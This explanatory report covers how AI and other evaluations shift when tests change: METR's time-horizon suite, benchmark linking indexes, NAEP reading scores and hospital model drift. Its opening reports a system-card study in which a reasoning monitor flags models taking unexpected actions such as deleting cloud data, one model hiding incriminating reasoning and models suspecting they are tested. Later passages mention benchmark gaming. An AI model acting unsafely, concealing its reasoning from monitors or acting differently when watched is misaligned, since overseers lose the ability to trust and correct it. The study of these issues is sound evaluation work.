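OpenAI's next forecast was about coding work inside the company. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same 54,218 past Codex tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or higher. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once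 in a thousand comparisons.

However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Astra was also more likely to suspect a test. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. After excluding every task in which either model showed such signs, OpenAI still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. The remaining tasks may include some in which a model suspected a test but didn't say so in its reasoning.

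OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. It also found that reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in real and simulated use. But Sol suspected a test less than a third as often as Astra did, so a simulation that looks fairly realistic to Sol may look less realistic to Astra.

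## METR's change of task suite in 2026

The evaluation organisation METR changed its best-known test in January 2026. It ran several models on both the old and new versions and published the results, so outsiders can see how much the scores moved when only the test changed. OpenAI, by contrast, could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation in the meantime.

### Measuring models in human time

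The test measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure because individual benchmarks saturate quickly and have no common scale. An hour of human work should in principle mean the same on any set of tasks, so METR could replace tasks without starting a new series.

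The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

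METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its estimates, lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed another third every time. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of each length are in the suite.

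### What METR changed

METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Models were getting close to that limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The suite had too few long tasks to show how much higher the horizon might be.

| | Old suite | New suite |
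|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, relative to its estimate | 4.4× | 2.3× |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new figure for how long the task takes a human, and 13 got both. METR left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. It mostly revised or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could pass without doing the work. All the new tasks come from HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original study.

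At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, testing software it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. This could affect scores too, because the two systems use different scaffolds and prompts.

### Separating the tasks from the software

To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three of the five on the new tasks in both. The table shows the models' horizons in minutes.

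| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not compared | not compared |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not compared | not compared |

METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software. The results on the new tasks support this, since no model's horizon differed by more than three minutes between Vivaria and Inspect. On the old tasks, however, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer in Inspect, but its scores on individual tasks did not differ significantly, so that gap could be due to chance.

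The size of each effect also depends on which change comes first. The same is true when an auditor splits a change in failure rate into a part due to the system and a part due to the mix of cases. If the tasks change first, the new tasks add 22 minutes to o3's horizon and the new software adds 3. If the software changes first, it lowers the horizon by 16 minutes, and the new tasks then add 41. For GPT-4o, whichever change comes first seems to explain most of the fall in its horizon.

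The five models do not include GPT-5 or the two GPT-4 versions whose estimates later moved most. But METR had run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before that model was withdrawn, so the software cannot be the reason the model's estimate fell.

### Fourteen models out of 33

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, as also happened in Facchini's bias audit. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

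| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so no single factor converts old horizons into new ones. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one.

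Kwa and colleagues had argued that the rate of growth is more certain than any one model's horizon, because a suite with unusually easy or hard tasks would shift every model's estimate in the same direction. The new suite instead moved the estimates at the two ends of the trend in opposite directions, which changes the rate of growth.

GPT-4's horizon may also be particularly hard to estimate precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take two minutes. All four GPT-4 estimates in the table are between two and 30 minutes. Because the chance of success barely changes with task length in that range, a small change in the results can move the 50% point a long way.

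### How the growth rate changed

For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. A doubling time of *d* days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/*d*) in a year:

- old suite: 2^(365/165) ≈ 4.6
- new suite: 2^(365/131) ≈ 6.9

METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but over two years the old rate multiplies the horizon by about 21 and the new one by about 48. The trends from the two suites would therefore give quite different dates for when models will manage month-long projects.

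Part of the difference could come from METR fitting the two trends to overlapping but not identical groups of models. METR also points out that 131 days is within the old trend's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is not very reassuring, because that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one, 53 of them in revised form. The two results should therefore have been closer than the interval suggests.

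METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks that would make the additions match the existing ones, so the new suite measures something slightly different from the old one. METR considers the new suite better overall despite this drawback. In a note on the limits of the measure, also from January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the distribution behind the suite is not very well defined, and that other reasonable choices could produce quite different trends.

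None of this is visible in METR's best-known series, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019. METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates for later models, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. Dividing the growth at GPT-4 and counting it in doublings from GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds makes the reason clearer.

| Period | Doublings, old suite | Doublings, joined series |
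|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Whole period | 13.1 | 13.2 |

GPT-4's lower estimate makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. These changes nearly cancel over the whole series, because its start is the same by construction and its end moved by only 11%. The joined series fits a straight line slightly less well on a logarithmic scale, which is slight evidence that the middle has shifted.

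The growth from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the joined series reflects changes in both the model and the task suite, and nobody can separate their effects without running GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. The error is probably limited because the number of very short tasks, which matter most for models with horizons of a few seconds, stayed at 66.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake unrelated to the tasks or the models. Its curve-fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction therefore cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short.

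METR's estimate of a 131-day doubling time predates the correction. The lower horizons for recent models slow the estimated growth only slightly, because a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and there were 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

This kind of change is much easier to handle than a change of tasks. METR could recalculate the horizons from stored results without rerunning any models, so the correction could also cover models that were no longer available. An auditor who keeps the result of every attempt can correct an analysis years later, but cannot test a withdrawn model on new tasks.

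The choice of analysis matters more as models approach the limit of the suite. In a follow-up to the correction, a METR researcher altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

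A few tasks can also shift a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the difference was 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four long machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these four. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

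### The shortage of human timings

The new suite has 31 long tasks, more than twice as many as the old one, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. The other 26 rely on estimates, usually by a METR researcher. METR compared earlier estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, which for a task listed at 12 hours means between 3 and 48 hours.

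The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, which is another case of regression to the mean. METR roughly calculates that correcting for errors in task length would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Accounting for failed human attempts would have the opposite effect. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, and in the original study people succeeded in just 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the adjustment would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

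In the same analysis, ErnestScribbler tried different assumptions about human times, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons, at least to errors in timing. The finding does not extend to changes in the tasks, and METR's change of tasks shortened the doubling time by 21%. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might distort the growth rate.

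### A larger suite in November

The improvement in precision did not last. METR added Opus 4.6 to its estimates on 20 February, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was about 5.5 times the estimate, worse than the 4.4 times for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. By April, Lee (2026) was suggesting in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

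METR published another update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version of the task suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

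In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Software cannot grade this kind of work as pass or fail, as it did for the earlier suites. To compare future models on the same task, METR will have to keep both the instructions and its staff's standards constant.

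## Linking scores when the test changes: school assessment and AI indexes

School examiners had to compare scores from old and new tests long before AI evaluators did. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme, has tested national samples of students in reading, mathematics and other subjects since 1969. It revised its design in 1986, and that year's reading scores were hard to believe.

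### The reading scores of 1986

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to read much worse in 1986 than students of the same age had in 1984, while 13-year-olds appeared to read slightly better. It was hard to see what could have harmed the youngest and oldest groups within two years but not the middle one. Rothman (1988) reported that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18 years. Officials held the results back for months. According to Education Week (1990), they published them in 1988 without any comparison with earlier years.

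NAEP changed in many ways at once in 1986. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, lists a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects. Many of the reading questions were the same as in 1984, but they appeared in different booklets, in a different order and next to different material.

In 1988 NAEP tested whether changes in the test booklets had affected scores. It gave the 1984 version to one random sample of students and the 1986 version to another. Both samples came from the same population in the same year, so any difference between their scores had to come from the test or from chance. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) traced much of the apparent decline to these changes.

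Beaton advised that anyone who wants to measure change should not change the measure. But schools change what they teach, and a reading test frozen in 1984 would gradually become less relevant to their teaching. NAEP therefore runs two tests. The main assessment follows changes in the curriculum and in testing methods. The long-term trend assessment repeats the same questions and procedures as closely as possible, and its scores are not comparable with the main ones. By the time NCES, the government's education statistics centre, published its *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005), the programme had three decades of results.

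Even the trend test needed modernising in 2004, so NAEP gave the old and new versions to separate samples that year to link the two series. In the latest results, released in June 2026, the average 9-year-old scored 4 points higher than in 2022, largely because struggling students improved, while teenagers' scores were disappointing (Mahnken (2026), in *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds*). That gain would be hard to interpret if the test had changed too.

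### Common items and common systems

To link two tests, an evaluator needs a bridge, which consists of cases or systems with results under both.

With a common-item bridge, the new test keeps some of the old cases. The evaluator measures how much this year's system has improved on last year's by comparing their scores on the shared cases, then uses this year's score on the new cases to estimate how hard they are. The NAEP reading anomaly exposed a weakness in this method, because it showed that a question can become harder when its surroundings change. AI evaluators usually run each case separately, so neighbouring questions matter less, but a new prompt, scaffold, time limit or grader can still make a retained case harder, as the new booklets did with NAEP's questions. Retained cases also have more time to leak into training data, as some from SWE-bench Verified did.

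A common-system bridge links two tests by giving both to the same systems. This is awkward with children, who get tired and remember questions, and NAEP compared random samples of students instead. A model that starts afresh each time can take any number of tests, and METR re-estimated 14 models this way when it changed its task suite. The method stops working once providers retire the old systems. It also needs systems that neither pass nor fail almost everything on either test.

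### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use common systems to put dozens of benchmarks on one scale. Three of the researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their formula resembles those of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams:

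expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model *m* has one capability, C_m, and each benchmark *b* has one difficulty, D_b, and one slope, α_b. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. In the paper's notation, the expected score is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

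Suppose that an old test has difficulty 0, a new test has unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1.

1. Model A scores 88% on the old test. The formula gives 88% when capability exceeds difficulty by about 2, so A's capability is 2.
2. A scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty equals A's capability, which is 2.
3. Model B never took the old test, but scores 73% on the new one. The formula gives 73% for a difference of 1, so B's capability is 3.

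The link also predicts that B would have scored about 95% on the old test.

These estimates all rely on A's old score. Suppose A had seen some of the old questions in training, and its true capability is 1.5. Without having seen them, it would have scored about 82%, six percentage points lower than it did. The new test's difficulty is then 1.5 and B's capability is 2.5, so the link has overstated B's capability by 0.5, even though B never took the old test and its own score is uncontaminated.

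B's lead over A is still 1, because both took the new test, but comparisons with older models are distorted. If a third model had an uninflated score of 73% on the old test, its capability is 1, and B appears to be 2 units ahead of it when the true lead is 1.5.

Bridge models that score close to full marks make such errors worse. One extra percentage point raises the estimated capability by 0.04 when the score is around 50%, but by about 0.4 when the score goes from 97% to 98%.

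Using more bridge models reduces the error if the questions leaked to only some of them. With four equally weighted models, overrating one by 0.5 shifts the new test's estimated difficulty by about 0.13. But if the same leak affects all four, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and it carries over to the next link. An evaluator who replaces the test three times and overrates the bridge models by 0.5 each time ends up with scores that are 1.5 units too high.

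The evaluator also cannot estimate the new test's slope from a single bridge model. If the slope were 2, B's 73% would put its capability at 2.5. The evaluator needs at least two bridge models with different scores to estimate the difficulty and the slope, and more to check whether the formula fits.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. Their software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Every model with results on two benchmarks helps to link them.

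The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

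Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Methodology* page, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The page also shows how much slopes can differ. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% requires an increase of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

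With a linked scale, Epoch AI can track progress for longer than most single benchmarks remain useful. It finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this reasoning.

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. An auditor who quotes an ECI score should therefore give its date.

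### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler index. The company tests models from many developers and takes a weighted average of each model's scores. When tests become too easy or too exposed, it replaces them and gives the index a new version number, so the highest score sometimes falls from one version to the next.

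| Date | Version | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3.0 | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 4.0 | 60 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 |
| November 2026 | 5.0.1 | 65 |

In January, Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests with harder ones, and the top score fell by 23 points, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported, although the best models had not become worse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings* gives the top score for November, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing it with August's 63 would suggest almost no progress in three months, but on version 5 alone the top score had risen by 7 points since October.

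Smaller updates affect the scores too. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated the tasks and grader of a fourth. The company reported that scores rose slightly as a result, while the rankings stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index on 28 October 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, tests with private questions or hidden answers carried 60% of the weight for the first time. When it released version 4.2 in September, the company had said it was adding private test sets to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

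The new version also widened the apparent gap between closed and open-weight models. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. IT之家 concludes that the new version removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions.

That may be part of the explanation, but the gap would probably have changed even without contamination, because the tasks are different. New tests or new selections of questions make up half of version 5, according to the weights in the company's version history, and a test that the company upgraded makes up another 15%. The company dropped its tests of scientific programming and long documents, among others, and added one in which models do scientific work in a command-line terminal. Closed models may be better at the new tasks.

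Contamination alone also does not explain the results on individual tests well. If open models owed their earlier scores mainly to leaked questions, the gaps should be widest on the private tests. IT之家 found the most striking gaps on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, the new terminal test. Artificial Analysis does not list HLE-Diamond as private, and Terminal-Bench-Science does not appear to be private either. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test has a weight of 10%, so this difference accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

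On FrontierCode 2.0, one of the private tests, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

A harder test can widen the gap between two models' scores even when neither model has changed. Suppose two models have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.5, and neither has seen any of the questions. On a test of difficulty 0 and slope 1, they score about 95% and 92%. On a test of difficulty 2.75, they score about 56% and 44%, so the gap grows from 3 points to 12. The Artificial Analysis index was further from its ceiling than the first test in this example, so the effect there was probably smaller.

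The 12-point gap also depends on what counts as an open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its developer, Moonshot AI, had not yet released its weights when version 5 appeared. The best models that people could already download scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. IT之家 does not name the open model that was 3 points behind on version 4.3, so the two gaps may not involve the same pair of models.

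Earlier changes in the gap are just as hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at 6 points in April. By July, Kimi K3 was within 3 points of the leader, according to the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). But the company had moved its index from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June, so some of the narrowing could have come from the new tests.

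Versions 4.3 and 5 share four tests, which Artificial Analysis could use as a common-item bridge. The gap between two models on those tests should be about the same in both versions, apart from differences in weight. Any remaining change in the gap between their index scores would have to come from the tests that the company replaced. To tell contamination from difficulty, the company would also need matched private questions, like those that researchers wrote for the school arithmetic test.

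On Epoch AI's linked scale, open models have been about 8 points, or roughly four months, behind since January 2026 (Epoch AI). This figure does not jump whenever another organisation replaces its tests, but contamination can still distort it. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models may optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the true gap is larger.

### A separate index for comparisons over time

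With version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a Progress Index for comparing models released years apart. The index covers the main language models since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's method. Artificial Analysis describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, estimated with item response theory. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page uses the Progress Index for charts of progress over time and the Intelligence Index for rankings of current models.

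NAEP similarly separated its trend test from its main test, but the Progress Index has no fixed set of questions. Students who take NAEP's trend test answer much the same questions as earlier students did. A model from 2022 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, so the gap between their Progress Index scores depends on a chain of other models linking them and on the formula.

The website Globaia needed a scale of this kind. It had used the Intelligence Index for a chart of the AI race since 2023, but switched to the ECI because version 5 of the index gave new scores only to the newest models.

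Outsiders can also build their own links if an organisation publishes its results test by test. The Substack writer datamager did this using Artificial Analysis's results and archived web pages. To keep such a series going, datamager wants at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, though only two were hard enough at the time. The other conditions are that no test has more than 40% of the influence and that any test likely to saturate within six months gets a replacement.

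### Does one scale fit all the tests?

The formula assumes that each model has a single capability that applies to coding, mathematics, images and everything else. Educational testers make a similar assumption about much narrower tests. In *Assessment of the Dimensionality of NAEP Year 15 Reading Data*, Zwick (1986) used four statistical methods to check whether a single scale was adequate for reading alone.

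Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe an AI model, but find that one works fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The exceptions follow a pattern, apparently because the developers concentrated on different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

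This means that the choice of bridge models can change the result of a link. In the example with A and B, suppose A has a general capability of 2 but is unusually good at coding, where it performs like a model at 2.5. The new test is a coding test of difficulty 2, and A scores 62% on it. An evaluator who assumes that A's capability is 2 will conclude that the test's difficulty is only 1.5. If B scores 73%, the evaluator will estimate its capability at 2.5 instead of 3. The specialised bridge model therefore makes B look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by the contaminated one.

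Evaluators can check for this problem by estimating the new test's difficulty separately from each bridge model. If the estimates from Claude models differ from those from Gemini models, a single link will be wrong for at least one group. Separate scales can help, and Epoch AI publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. However, each specialized index covers fewer tests, so it has fewer results to link.

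A link also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. Contamination and differences in procedure both break this assumption. Some of the scores Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources, which often gave different models different scaffolds. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones.

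The formula is least reliable at the extremes. It assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the questions can make a perfect score impossible. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Old models are also hard to rank on new tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index ranks the small model Solar Mini above stronger models of its time, such as Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 2 70B. All of them score so low that their order means little.

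Another objection is that a benchmark's weight depends on how its questions are grouped. Item response theory normally uses the result for every question, but Ho and colleagues had only average scores for many benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same. The mix of benchmarks also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at these may get a higher capability score than its usefulness in other work justifies.

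Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's time horizons, which are measured differently. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks adds information, but weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything and any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

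Claims about the speed of progress require both a correct ranking and a scale on which one unit means the same at the bottom as at the top. The logistic formula determines the distances between scores, and another curve could produce the same ranking with different distances. If the scale stretches differences between recent models, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 (0.69 units a year) as before (0.35 units a year). When they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

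## Hospital prediction models tested on successive groups of patients

Many hospitals use prediction models to estimate each patient's risk of an event such as kidney injury or death. A hospital may run the same model for years, so unlike Epoch AI, it does not have to link scores from different tests. Each year's patients form a new cohort, and the hospital later learns what happened to them. If the model's formula and the definition of the event stay the same, a change in accuracy must come from the patients, their care, the way staff record information, or chance.

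### Seven models and nine later years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models to predict kidney injury that begins during a hospital stay. They then tested every model on each of the next nine years of admissions.

The studies looked at two kinds of accuracy, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a random patient who has the event got a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. For example, if a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should have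 the event.

A model can lose its calibration and keep its ranking. This invented model sorts 1,000 patients a year into two groups.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted cases | Cases in year 1 | Cases in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| High risk | 200 | 30% | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The AUROC is 0.80 in the first year and 0.79 in the tenth, but by then the model predicts twice as many cases as occur. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would still treat the whole high-risk group, even though its real risk is now 15%.

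Davis and colleagues found a milder version of this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that all seven models kept their discrimination, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75. But the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% at the end would have overestimated it by about a quarter.

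The overestimates kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that also covered deaths within 30 days of admission, found that one regression method drifted about as little as the random forest, so low drift isn't unique to machine learning.

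EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is a more extreme case. Van Calster and colleagues describe its results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. A hospital with typical patients and a 5% death rate would then have looked good compared with the prediction, even though its death rate was nearly twice the average.

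Drift also affects decisions about individual patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model for intensive care that researchers trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010.

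Retraining can narrow the gap between predicted and observed risk. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a simulation in which this gap averaged 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points with no retraining.

### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

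*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Only 843 of these, or 12%, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert was most likely to help.

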